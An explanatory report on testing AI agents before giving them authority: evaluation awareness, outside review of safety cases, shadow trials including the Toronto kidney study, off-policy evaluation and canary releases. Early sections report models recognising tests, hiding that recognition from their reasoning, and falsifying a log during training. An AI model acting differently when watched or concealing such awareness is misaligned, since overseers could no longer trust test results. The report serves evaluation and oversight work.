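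In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this awareness had grown during one training run. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines that run in more detail. The run was part of o3's training and came before any safety training. In tests of whether the model would behave well, the share of samples in which its written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, even though the run had not trained the model on tests of this kind. In tests of pure ability, the share stayed at zero.

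The model's broader habit of reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor its work increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred in a test where reasoning length hardly changed. In that test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of samples with such reasoning later fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent by release, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its suspicions.

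Counts of how often a model says it suspects a test are ambiguous. The trade site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such statements in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may mention them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the two measures moved in opposite directions. From Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6, the share of tests that the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent, while the share in which it mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent.

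Asking a model directly gives a better idea of what it can notice. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

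Li and colleagues also found that a fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, could understate another model's score by up to 0.08. The results also depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts, because all the judges rated those by Claude models as less test-like. It is harder to rule out that the question itself makes the model suspect a test, or that a model answers falsely to hide its awareness.

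Researchers can also look for signs in a model's internal activity that it knows it is being tested, but Donnelly and colleagues found this unreliable. They trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam and 14.8 per cent of answers to ordinary users. They tried three families of detection methods that had no information about what the symbol meant. None consistently did better than chance at predicting when the symbol would appear, even though the model relied on obvious cues, which should have made this an easy case.

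A model may recognise a test without changing what it does. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. A tester can measure the effect by running each problem in two versions that differ only in the cues that suggest a test. The operations agent could receive the same fault once on servers named "test-01" to "test-10" and once on servers with ordinary names. If it is more careful on the first set, its audit score is too high.

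Developers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI's *deployment simulation* replays earlier conversations with real users through a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed about as much test awareness in these replays as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. OpenAI adds that replaying more conversations is enough to cover more kinds of misbehaviour. Outside evaluators have no access to such records, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ask in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* whether published conversations could serve instead.

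Replay seems the most promising of these remedies for an agent that already has a long record of similar work. It helps less with a task outside the validated envelope, because no earlier version of the agent has done that task for real users. The online shop could replay faults its engineers handled last year, but only up to the point where the agent departs from what the engineers did. After that, the sandbox has to simulate the servers' response.

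Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because behavioural tests alone are becoming less useful. Better access would help researchers improve methods for detecting whether a model knows it is being tested, but given Donnelly and colleagues' result, a detector that finds nothing does not prove that the model is unaware. Training a model not to reason about tests is even riskier because, as OpenAI warns, it might only teach the model to avoid detection.

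For now, Li and colleagues recommend publishing awareness scores beside the results of safety tests. The scores would not correct the results, but they would show readers which ones to doubt. The concern also depends on the candidate. A general-purpose model may well detect that a server is fake, but a small model that can only choose a number between 50 and 500 has no way to detect that it is being tested.

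### Review from outside

Engineers who have spent months on a candidate are poor judges of the argument for it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months.

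Some of their main objections concerned the claim itself rather than the test scores. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", said whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or explained how long the conclusion would remain valid. A usable claim for the operations agent would avoid these gaps. It might state that candidate 14, with its present tools, loses no more orders than the engineers' settings do on simulated evenings with up to 50,000 customers, and that the claim lapses when the server software changes.

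The reviewers also challenged the premise that an AI under ordinary oversight would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. In 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over 460 million dollars. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop one bad change that involved no stealth, which is also the main risk with an agent that edits server settings.

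Outside reviewers are not always free to publish what they find. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI's legal and communications staff the right to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also says the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Stricter tests for more autonomy

A candidate that will work under close supervision can pass an easier test than one that will work alone. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* defines four levels of autonomy. At L0 the agent only makes suggestions, and at L1 it proposes plans that a person approves. At L2 it acts within set boundaries and asks when it is unsure, and at L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards. If S(Λ) is the set of test scenarios for level Λ and θ(Λ) the pass mark, the rule is

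Λⱼ > Λᵢ ⟹ |S(Λⱼ)| > |S(Λᵢ)| and θ(Λⱼ) > θ(Λᵢ)

Each higher level thus needs more scenarios and a higher pass mark, and the engineers choose the numbers. For example, suppose that 5 per cent of the operations agent's changes are bad, and that an engineer who must approve each change catches four in five of the bad ones. One per cent of the changes then do damage. If the company removes the engineer and wants the same result, the agent has to be right 99 per cent of the time instead of 95.

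The higher mark needs more cases because it leaves less room for error. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2 percentage points with about 3,700 cases. That margin might be tolerable when the company accepts a 5 per cent failure rate, but it is useless when the limit is 1 per cent. A margin of 0.4 points would take about 94,000 cases. Methods designed for rare failures need far fewer cases, though they also need more as the limit falls.

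The paper's scheme approves agents that pass at least 95 per cent of their scenarios, sends those that pass between 80 and 95 per cent to a person for review, and blocks the rest. These thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has checked them against incidents in real use. No agent in the pilot study reached 95 per cent. One of the two researchers founded the company whose platform the study evaluates.

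A pass rate also depends on what the scenarios cover. The pilot study compared four ways of generating them automatically for banks, insurers and hospitals. The best covered only 48.3 per cent of 125 legal requirements on average, so an agent could pass every scenario while more than half of its obligations went untested. When the researchers planted 25 known faults in agents, the scenarios exposed between 40 and 57 per cent of them. The online shop therefore has another reason to submit candidates with known faults. It should also look at which scenarios a real candidate fails, because an agent that passes 95 per cent of them may have failed every one that involved the payment servers.

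## Shadow testing on live cases without acting

The sandbox contains only the cases that engineers thought to copy, simulate or invent. Once the operations agent has passed its tests there, the company can connect it to the live servers' health reports and record what it would do about today's faults. The engineers repair each fault as usual, without seeing the agent's proposals. This is a *shadow test*, in which a candidate system works on live cases but nobody acts on its recorded outputs. In medicine, this is called a "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" or "shadow evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, in context*).

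A sandbox has no live cases, even if it replays last month's traffic. In advisory use, the cases are live, but the people doing the job see the output and may follow it. In a canary release, the candidate acts on a small share of live cases. A shadow test can easily become advisory use by accident. If an engineer sees the agent's proposal before choosing a setting, the proposal may influence the choice, and their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the agent was right.

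### The Toronto silent trial

A shadow test in Toronto in 2020 exposed a fault that an ordinary test had missed. Some infants have hydronephrosis, in which one or both kidneys swell because urine does not drain properly. In some of them it resolves by itself, while others need an operation to relieve an obstruction. Doctors usually scan these children with ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and sometimes order tests that involve catheters and radiation. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that predicts from the ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery.

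The original data contained 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients, because the team counted a kidney again at every scan. They kept a random 20 per cent of the data for testing, where the model had an AUROC of 0.90.

*AUROC* stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but there is a simpler way to read it. Pick one obstructed and one unobstructed kidney at random. If s is the model's score, then

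AUROC = Pr[ s(obstructed) > s(unobstructed) ] + ½ Pr[ s(obstructed) = s(unobstructed) ]

A model that always ranks the obstructed kidney higher has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a doctor also needs a cut-off. Two other measures describe the model's performance at a given cut-off. *Sensitivity* is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag.

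From August to December 2020, clinicians treated new patients as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and recorded its predictions, which the clinicians did not see. The researchers later looked up which children had gone on to surgery. On these 523 kidneys from 150 patients, the AUROC was 0.50, and the model had flagged every kidney as obstructed. The confidence interval around the AUROC had zero width, which suggests that the model gave practically every kidney the same score.

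The team considered three possible causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42 per cent instead of 36. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. The team first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the AUROC to 0.51. Setting all the ages to zero brought it to 0.57, and doing the same with the sides brought it to 0.54.

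They then found that the original images were JPEGs, a format that discards some detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which lose no detail. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85.

| Test cases | Model and data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of the original set | Images only | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First silent trial | Images only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
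| First silent trial | Age and side added | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| First silent trial | Age and side added, images saved as JPEGs | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| First silent trial | Images only, saved as JPEGs | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Second silent trial | Retrained on both earlier sets, with age and side | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Second silent trial | Retrained on both earlier sets, images only | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

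The retrospective test could not have revealed the fault, because its images came from the same collection of JPEGs as the training images. A random split cannot detect a model's dependence on something all the files share. The fault lay in the route from the scanner to the model, which a stored dataset bypasses. The split may also have inflated the test results. Kwong and colleagues describe it only as random, and if it put scans of one child in both sets, they tested the model on some of the kidneys it had trained on.

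The silent trial uncovered a difference in file format. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) comment in *AI as an intervention* that reviewing the differences between the two groups beforehand could have saved time and resources. That is fair, but the review would have helped only if it had covered file formats as well as patients. Age and side were plausible causes, but correcting for them achieved almost nothing.

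The 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team used the first trial's cases to find the repair. Under Lonkar's rule for audit sets, the repaired model had to be tested on new cases. In a second silent trial, of 711 new kidneys, its AUROC was 0.91. But the team had also retrained the model on the first trial's images, so nobody can tell how much of this result came from the file format and how much from the extra training.

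The AUROC also gives little idea of how many false alarms a clinic would see. In the second trial, the model with age and side flagged about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys, but it also flagged about 293 of the 636 unobstructed ones, so only about one flag in five was correct. The team had set the cut-off to favour sensitivity because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful. Sensitivity was above 90 per cent in every subgroup they could assess, but the 100 per cent figure for girls came from only six obstructed kidneys.

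### How hospitals run silent trials now

It is hard to say how often silent trials uncover failures like this, because hospitals report them so differently. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, 2026) searched three databases for trials published between 2015 and 2025 and found 891 articles, 75 of which met its criteria. Nearly all of the 75 reported AUROC or similar technical measures. Far fewer compared the system's outputs with what clinicians on the spot established about the patient, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The articles also contained relatively little about the people who would use the system.

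No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says some trials relied on measures with no clinical use, while others reported the bare minimum. An international group, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), is writing guidance. It wants silent trials to cover staff, workflow, law, cost and regulation as well as accuracy, and calls this wider version a "translational trial".

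Melissa McCradden, who leads the group, says in Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* that the silent trial was the "algorithm graveyard" at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. This suggests that many models fail in silent trials there, but it is one researcher's experience, not a count. McCradden also co-wrote the Toronto paper and the scoping review, and would like hospitals to make silent trials mandatory, so much of the case for these trials comes from people who run them.

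A silent trial can measure more than accuracy. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) lists whether the required data arrive reliably, whether more data are missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) adds how often patients are of a kind the model does not support. That figure shows an operator how often live work would take the system outside its validated envelope. In Toronto, producing a prediction took less than a minute. The team also surveyed 44 patients and families, and 68 per cent supported the use of AI in their care.

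Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a longer silent trial from January to June 2024. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, used data from a child's first day to predict whether the stay would be short (one to three days) or long. Their model was right for 88 per cent of patients in retrospective tests, but for only 77.6 per cent of 1,052 live admissions (76.6 per cent in another passage of the paper).

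The error rate rose from 12 per cent in the retrospective test to 22 per cent on live cases, although Rigny and colleagues call the two sets of results consistent. A different mix of short and long stays cannot explain most of the rise, because the share the model recognised fell from 91 to 82 per cent for long stays and from 79 to 70 per cent for short ones. The model could still be useful for planning beds, but a hospital relying on the retrospective figure would have expected about half as many mistakes as it got.

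In a separate pilot of advisory use at the same hospital, the researchers showed intensive-care clinicians the records of similar past patients for 25 new cases. The clinicians rated the records' usefulness at 4.2 out of 10 on average. Rigny and colleagues interpret this middling score as a good sign, arguing that a very high one would mean the clinicians already knew what the records showed. But it could equally mean that the records were only moderately useful.

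### The outcome of an action nobody took

Length of stay suits a silent trial well, because the hospital records when each admission ends whether or not anyone predicted it. A system that proposes actions is harder to test this way. Suppose that on a busy evening the engineers set a limit of 120 customers per server, while the operations agent, in shadow, proposed 150. The testers can see from the log how the servers performed at 120, but they have no way to observe how the servers would have performed at 150 that evening.

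The main limit of shadow testing is that it doesn't show whether the agent's proposal would have worked in cases where the engineers did something else. A larger log does not remove this limit. Suppose the log contains 1,000 faults. In 900 of them, the agent proposed what the engineers did, and 18 of those repairs failed. In the other 100, it proposed something else. The agent's failure rate is 1.8 per cent if all 100 alternatives would have worked, and 11.8 per cent if none would have. The log alone cannot narrow this range, and the 100 disagreements are the cases in which giving the agent authority would change what happens.

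Joshi and colleagues base their view of medical AI on the same point, that a system that changes what doctors do is an intervention on the patient, so its value depends on the effect of the changed decisions. They recommend silent trials to learn how a model behaves under local conditions, and treat its effect on patients as a separate causal question.

Even when a model only makes predictions, the outcomes needed to check them can be missing. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that look for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much and which many patients never have. A silent trial that relied on existing records could score the model only on patients whose doctors had ordered both tests. The disease occurs at a different rate in the other patients, so the share of correct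 alarms among them could be quite different.

The problem grows when a task takes several steps. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps, and at each one the agent proposes what the engineers do with a probability of 95 per cent. If the steps are independent, the probability that it agrees with them all the way through is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

In the other 64 per cent of repairs, the agent at some point proposes a step that nobody carries out, and from then on the servers are in a state that the engineers produced. If the testers let the agent continue from there, they get a proposal for every step but never see how it deals with the consequences of its own choices. If they stop at the first disagreement, they get no data on the rest of the repair. To match the engineers at every step in 90 per cent of repairs, the agent would have to agree with 99.5 per cent of steps.

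Steps in real repairs are not independent, because some faults are harder than others. If the agent agreed with every step in half the repairs and with 90 per cent of steps in the other half, average agreement would still be 95 per cent, but the agent would agree with every step in about 56 per cent of repairs. Nearly all of these would be the easy ones, so the complete runs would make the agent look better than it is. A capable agent might also notice that its changes never take effect and conclude that it is being tested, even though the faults are real.

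### Reweighting the record

Statisticians can sometimes learn more from such a log by giving some runs more weight than others. This is a form of *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data produced by one policy to estimate how well another would perform. Joshi and colleagues want developers of medical AI to use off-policy evaluation more, and say that it remains largely unknown or underused.

Let p(a | s) be the probability that the engineers take action a in situation s, and q(a | s) the probability that the agent would. If a run has T steps, its *importance weight* is

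w = [ q(a₁ | s₁) / p(a₁ | s₁) ] × … × [ q(a_T | s_T) / p(a_T | s_T) ]

If G is the score of a run, the estimate of the agent's average score from n runs is

V = ( w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ ) / n

where w₁ is now the weight of the first run, w₂ that of the second, and so on. A run counts for more if the agent would have been more likely than the engineers to produce it.

A single step shows why this works. Suppose the engineers choose a limit of 120 on 80 per cent of evenings and 150 on the rest, and that the agent would choose 120 on 60 per cent and 150 on 40. An evening at 120 gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and an evening at 150 gets 0.4/0.2 = 2. If the average score is 0.9 at 120 and 0.7 at 150, the weighted average is

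0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.82

The agent would have scored 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82, compared with the engineers' own average of 0.86. Getting this estimate did not require the agent to act on any evening.

Over 20 such steps, the weights multiply. A typical run has 16 choices of 120 and four of 150, so its weight is 0.75¹⁶ × 2⁴, or about 0.16. A run with ten of each has a weight of about 58, but the engineers produce only about two of those in 1,000. The average weight is still 1 in theory, so the estimate is right on average, but a few unusual runs dominate it. A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged runs by the average squared weight to find how many runs by the agent itself would give the same precision. The average squared weight is 1.25 for one step and 1.25²⁰, or about 87, for twenty. A log of 1,000 runs would therefore give about as precise an estimate as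 12 runs by the agent itself.

If the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, q is 1 for that choice and 0 for every other, so a single disagreement gives the whole run a weight of zero. With 95 per cent agreement at each step, 64 per cent of the runs get a weight of zero, and each of the remaining 36 per cent gets a weight of about 2.8. Testers can cap the largest weights to make the estimate more stable, but this biases it away from the agent's true average.

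Weighting can't help evaluate an action the engineers never take. If nobody has ever set a limit of 200, the log contains no run with that limit to count more heavily. Tasks far outside the validated envelope will often involve such actions, so the method works best for candidates that differ only slightly from the incumbent.

The estimate also requires the engineers' probabilities, which nobody writes down, so the company has to infer them from the log. The log has to include everything that influenced the engineers' choices. Suppose an engineer picks 150 only after hearing from marketing that a sale has ended and traffic will fall. If the log omits that conversation, 150 will look safer than it is. Joshi and colleagues warn that off-policy methods depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

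### Agreement with people, and effects on them

When the real outcome is missing, testers tend to score a candidate by how often it agrees with the people who do the job. The Toronto trial did something similar by counting a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate can vary with the patient's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changes in guidelines. If surgeons operated on some children who would have recovered anyway, a model that reproduced those decisions would score better than one that recognised which children did not need surgery.

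The online shop has the same difficulty. If its engineers usually set limits too low, an agent that found better settings would appear to make mistakes. When the agent and an engineer disagree, the company could ask a panel of experienced engineers to compare the two proposals without telling them which is the agent's. It could also replay some of the disagreements in the sandbox. Either check would be more informative than the rate of agreement, but wouldn't show what would really have happened.

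For predictions, though, a shadow test has an advantage over live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, cites work showing that a successful model can appear to get worse once people act on it. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and the nurses prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm. During a shadow test nobody sees the warnings, so they can't change the outcome, and the hospital gets a clean baseline for later monitoring.

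Because of this isolation, a shadow test cannot show how people respond to the output. El Arab and colleagues report a probable case of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, in a radiology service already using its system. In another study, AI assistance improved doctors' average performance but also led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones. A silent trial would have missed both effects because clinicians would not have seen the output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns against treating a prospective trial as evidence of benefit if the system merely ran alongside care. Hospitals have to study these effects later, in live pilots.

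A shadow test of the operations agent leaves out the agent's effect on the engineer who will approve its changes. It cannot show what share of the bad settings that engineer would catch, or whether that share would fall after 200 good proposals in a row.

### Read-only operations agents

In computer operations, an agent can usefully investigate a live fault without changing anything. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on such agents and audited 22 systems that use language models in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. They rated each system by the most it did in tests without a new human decision, not by what its designers intended. Fourteen only gave advice. Six chose their own queries, read the results and decided what to look at next, but could not change the service. Only two could make changes, and neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in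 real operation.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that a company first replay historical incidents and then run the agent in a read-only shadow mode, where it investigates live alerts while people keep the authority to make changes. This partly solves the problem with sequences. Reading logs doesn't change the servers, so the agent can follow its own line of inquiry even where the engineers followed another. But if its next step would be a repair, the agent can't carry it out, and the test can't show what would have happened afterwards.

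Their definition requires only that the agent has no write access. If engineers read its diagnoses during an incident, the arrangement is also advisory, and the company should not count the engineers' agreement with the agent as independent evidence. The online shop could hide the agent's diagnoses from the engineers until they have closed the incident, then compare them with the engineers' own.

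To enforce the read-only limit, Zhao and colleagues put a broker between the agent and its tools. Each tool declares whether it reads, tests or writes, and the broker checks every request, removes secrets and enforces a budget. As in the sandbox, the agent can't access credentials or general command lines. Separating reading from writing takes care because the same interface can do both. For example, the software that routes requests between services can report on traffic and also redirect it.

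Reading can also cause harm. An agent that repeatedly searches months of logs can be expensive and might slow the servers it is investigating, which is one reason for the budget. The logs may also contain customers' personal details, or planted instructions that the agent must treat as data.

The company should score how the agent reached its diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 cases with known causes. The score for naming the correct service was 76.0 per cent, but it fell to 61.5 per cent when the answer also needed a verified causal path. Only 20.7 per cent of answers gave the complete set of root causes. An agent that names the right service for the wrong reason may propose the wrong repair. The log should also show how often the agent declined to answer, since it could raise its accuracy by attempting only the easy incidents.

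Zhao and colleagues would also return an agent to shadow mode after it has earned more authority, if the evidence for that authority no longer applies. They recommend tracking how often the agent abstains, how often people override it or roll back its changes, what its investigations cost, and how many incidents fall outside the approved kinds. If unsupported actions increase, or the set of measurements the agent receives changes, it should go back to shadow mode until new replay and canary results support its authority again. More generally, they would revoke a promotion after any material change to the evidence, tools or operating conditions.

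The change in measurements is the easiest of these to overlook because the agent stays the same. Zhao and colleagues note that log formats change between software releases and an agent may mistake a new format for a change in how the service behaves. The JPEG model in Toronto failed similarly when it received PNGs. If the online shop installs monitoring software that reports free memory in megabytes instead of as a percentage, the shop should return the agent's configuration work to shadow testing that day, before looking for the first bad setting. The agent could keep restarting servers if its restarts depend only on whether a server responds.

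## Canary release to a small share of real cases

The shadow test cannot show how the operations agent's proposals would have turned out when the engineers acted differently. The company can find out only by letting the agent act. In a *canary release*, a candidate acts for real on a small, bounded share of cases, under stopping conditions that the company sets beforehand. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas overcame the birds sooner than it overcame people.

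Companies that run large online services use the method to release software. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for the engineers who keep such services running, limits the trial in time as well as size and uses the results to decide whether the release should go ahead. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the *control*. Google's example is a new version that fails on 20 per cent of requests. Released everywhere at once, it would fail one request in five. If it handles only 5 per cent of the traffic and the old version never fails, the overall failure rate is

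0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

or 1 per cent.

Google also reports that new programs and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents, so the agent's new task is a natural candidate for a canary release. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for food delivery, puts more than 80 per cent of its service releases through a canary. They expect companies to need such checks more as AI writes more of the code.

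### Running the canary

The online shop first chooses the share, perhaps letting the agent change settings on 4 of its 400 servers. It picks the four at random, since choosing only quiet servers would make the agent look good. Lonkar lists other limits for a canary, including the users it affects, the tools it may call and how often, the data it may touch, and how long it runs.

The engineers keep managing the other 396 servers, which serve as the control. Google warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after, because many other things change over time. If the agent took over all the servers on a Monday, the company would be comparing a working day with a weekend.

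Next, the company chooses what to measure. Google recommends ranking measures by how well they reveal problems that users notice, and using perhaps a dozen at most. For the shop, failed orders and slow pages would rank high and processor use low, because processor use can rise without hurting anyone, and engineers soon learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off for no reason.

The company has to calculate each measure separately for the two groups. In Google's example, the canary had an error rate of 20 per cent, but a chart of the whole service would show only 1 per cent, which might look like ordinary noise. The measures should also cover only the time the canary is running. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the software counts errors over the past hour, the canary's count may include errors that occurred before it began.

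The comparison can also fail because the two groups share equipment. All 400 servers probably use one database. If the agent's settings open too many connections to it, every server slows down, and the canary looks no worse than the control. For this reason, Google recommends absolute limits as well as comparisons. The shop could stop the canary whenever the two groups together lose more than 2 per cent of orders.

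Software can enforce such limits automatically, but a person also needs the power to stop the canary for reasons the written limits don't cover. Lonkar asks for an explicit authority to stop. At the shop, the engineer on duty should have this authority and must not need permission from the manager waiting for the launch.

If all goes well, the company widens the canary in steps, perhaps from 4 servers to 20, then 100, then all 400. Google advises judging the first small stage by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and saving subtler measures for the larger stages, which produce enough data for them. Slowdowns typically appear only under heavy load, so every stage at the shop should include a Friday evening.

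### Four states, and a candidate that stays frozen

Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution gives every new version one of four states. A version is a *candidate* once the engineers have frozen it, and *audit-passed* once it has met the statistical and mandatory requirements of the earlier audit. In the *canary* state, it runs with limited traffic, permissions or workload. It becomes *committed* and replaces the incumbent only after it also meets the canary criteria.

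A version that fails the audit goes no further. If it fails in the canary, the company contains it, restores the incumbent and repairs what damage it can. The scheme has no separate state for a shadow test, but Lonkar suggests that if an agent can modify records or trigger processes elsewhere, shadow running or case-by-case approval may suit it better than live execution. The online shop would run its shadow test between the second and third states.

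The candidate must not change during the canary, because the company would then be testing a different system from the one that passed the audit. A change would also leave too few cases on each version. If an engineer improves the agent's prompt after 1,000 of 2,000 planned cases, the canary ends with only 1,000 cases on each. The improved version counts as a new candidate, as it would if the change came after an audit, unless the company has separately justified a method for learning during live use.

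This rule is easy to break by accident with an agent that keeps a memory, because each note it writes itself after a repair slightly changes the system. During the canary, the company can discard new notes, or it can save them for training the next candidate and block the agent from reading them. The monitoring record should include the hashes of both the candidate and the incumbent, so that anyone can check later which version produced the results.

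### How many cases it takes

Suppose the shop has a second agent for deciding refund requests. The shop receives 10,000 requests a day, and its staff decide 1 per cent of them wrongly. The company wants to know whether the agent would be wrong 2 per cent of the time.

Two settings determine how many cases this takes. The *significance level* is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, here 5 per cent. The *power* is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, here 80 per cent. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the standard approximation for the number of cases in each group is

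n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 1 and 2 per cent,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

If the canary receives 5 per cent of the requests, or 500 a day, it needs about five days. The answer depends heavily on how bad the candidate is:

| Candidate's true failure rate, against 1% for the staff | Cases in each group | Time at 500 cases a day |
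|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 40 | 2 hours |
| 5% | 280 | 14 hours |
| 2% | 2,300 | 5 days |
| 1.5% | 7,700 | 15 days |
| 1.1% | 163,000 | 11 months |

A canary is therefore very good at catching a badly broken candidate but poor at catching one that is only slightly worse. The company can save some time by comparing the agent's cases with all 9,500 requests that staff decide each day, instead of with a sample of equal size. The same method then needs about 1,600 canary cases. Running the canary for a full week would still be sensible, because weekend requests may differ from weekday ones.

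The calculation assumes that the company runs the test once, at the end. If it tests at the 5 per cent level on each of five days and acts on the first positive result, then about 14 per cent of the time it will find a difference that doesn't exist. Lonkar therefore requires either statistics designed for repeated checks or fixed operational limits. For example, the company could stop at the 40th wrong refund in 2,500 cases. It can check this running total as often as it likes, because the total never falls. A candidate as good as the staff would make about 25 errors and reach 40 in fewer than one in 200 canary releases. A candidate that is wrong 2 per cent of the time would reach 40 in more than nine out of ten. An unusually difficult week could also stop a good candidate, but a comparison with the staff would help to reveal this.

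Rare disasters are beyond any canary of this size. Suppose that once in a million requests the agent publishes a customer's bank details. The chance that this happens at least once in 2,500 cases is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0025

or one in 400. At 500 cases a day, the first such failure would take five and a half years to appear on average. Once the agent handled all 10,000 daily requests, the company could expect one about every 100 days. A year-long canary would still miss the fault five times out of six. The company needs a different defence against it, such as giving the agent no access to bank details.

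For the operations agent, the company also has to treat orders and configuration changes as different units of evidence. If ten thousand orders pass through one new setting, the company learns a good deal about that setting but very little about the next one the agent will choose. At two changes a day, the agent would take more than three years to make 2,300 changes. The company could instead keep a canary for every change, even after the agent has gained wider authority, and apply each new setting to one server, then ten, then the rest. It can then catch bad settings one at a time without first having to prove that the agent seldom produces them.

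### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback can fail, for example if the candidate has stored data in a format that the old version can't read. Lonkar recommends preparing a recovery package with the previous configuration, the matching tool versions and the steps for reversing any data conversion. Lonkar also recommends testing the recovery procedure before anybody needs it.

Even a perfect rollback doesn't undo the candidate's effects on the outside world. The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but the customer may have spent it. Lonkar calls such repairs compensating actions, and recommends identifying irreversible actions before the candidate gets access to them.

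The company can choose the canary's actions with this in mind. The operations agent should begin with settings that a restart restores, such as the number of customers per server, and leave storage formats until much later. For actions that are only partly reversible, the company can cap the amount at stake and delay the moment when the action takes effect. If the agent takes r actions a day, each can cost at most m, the company needs t days to notice a fault and stop, and every action waits h days before it becomes final, then the largest possible loss is

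r × m × (t − h)

or zero if h is longer than t. Suppose the refund agent decides 500 requests a day with a cap of $50 each, and the company takes a day and a half to stop a fault. Without a delay, it could lose 500 × 50 × 1.5 = $37,500. If every refund waits one day before payment, the limit falls to $12,500, and with a two-day wait it falls to nothing.

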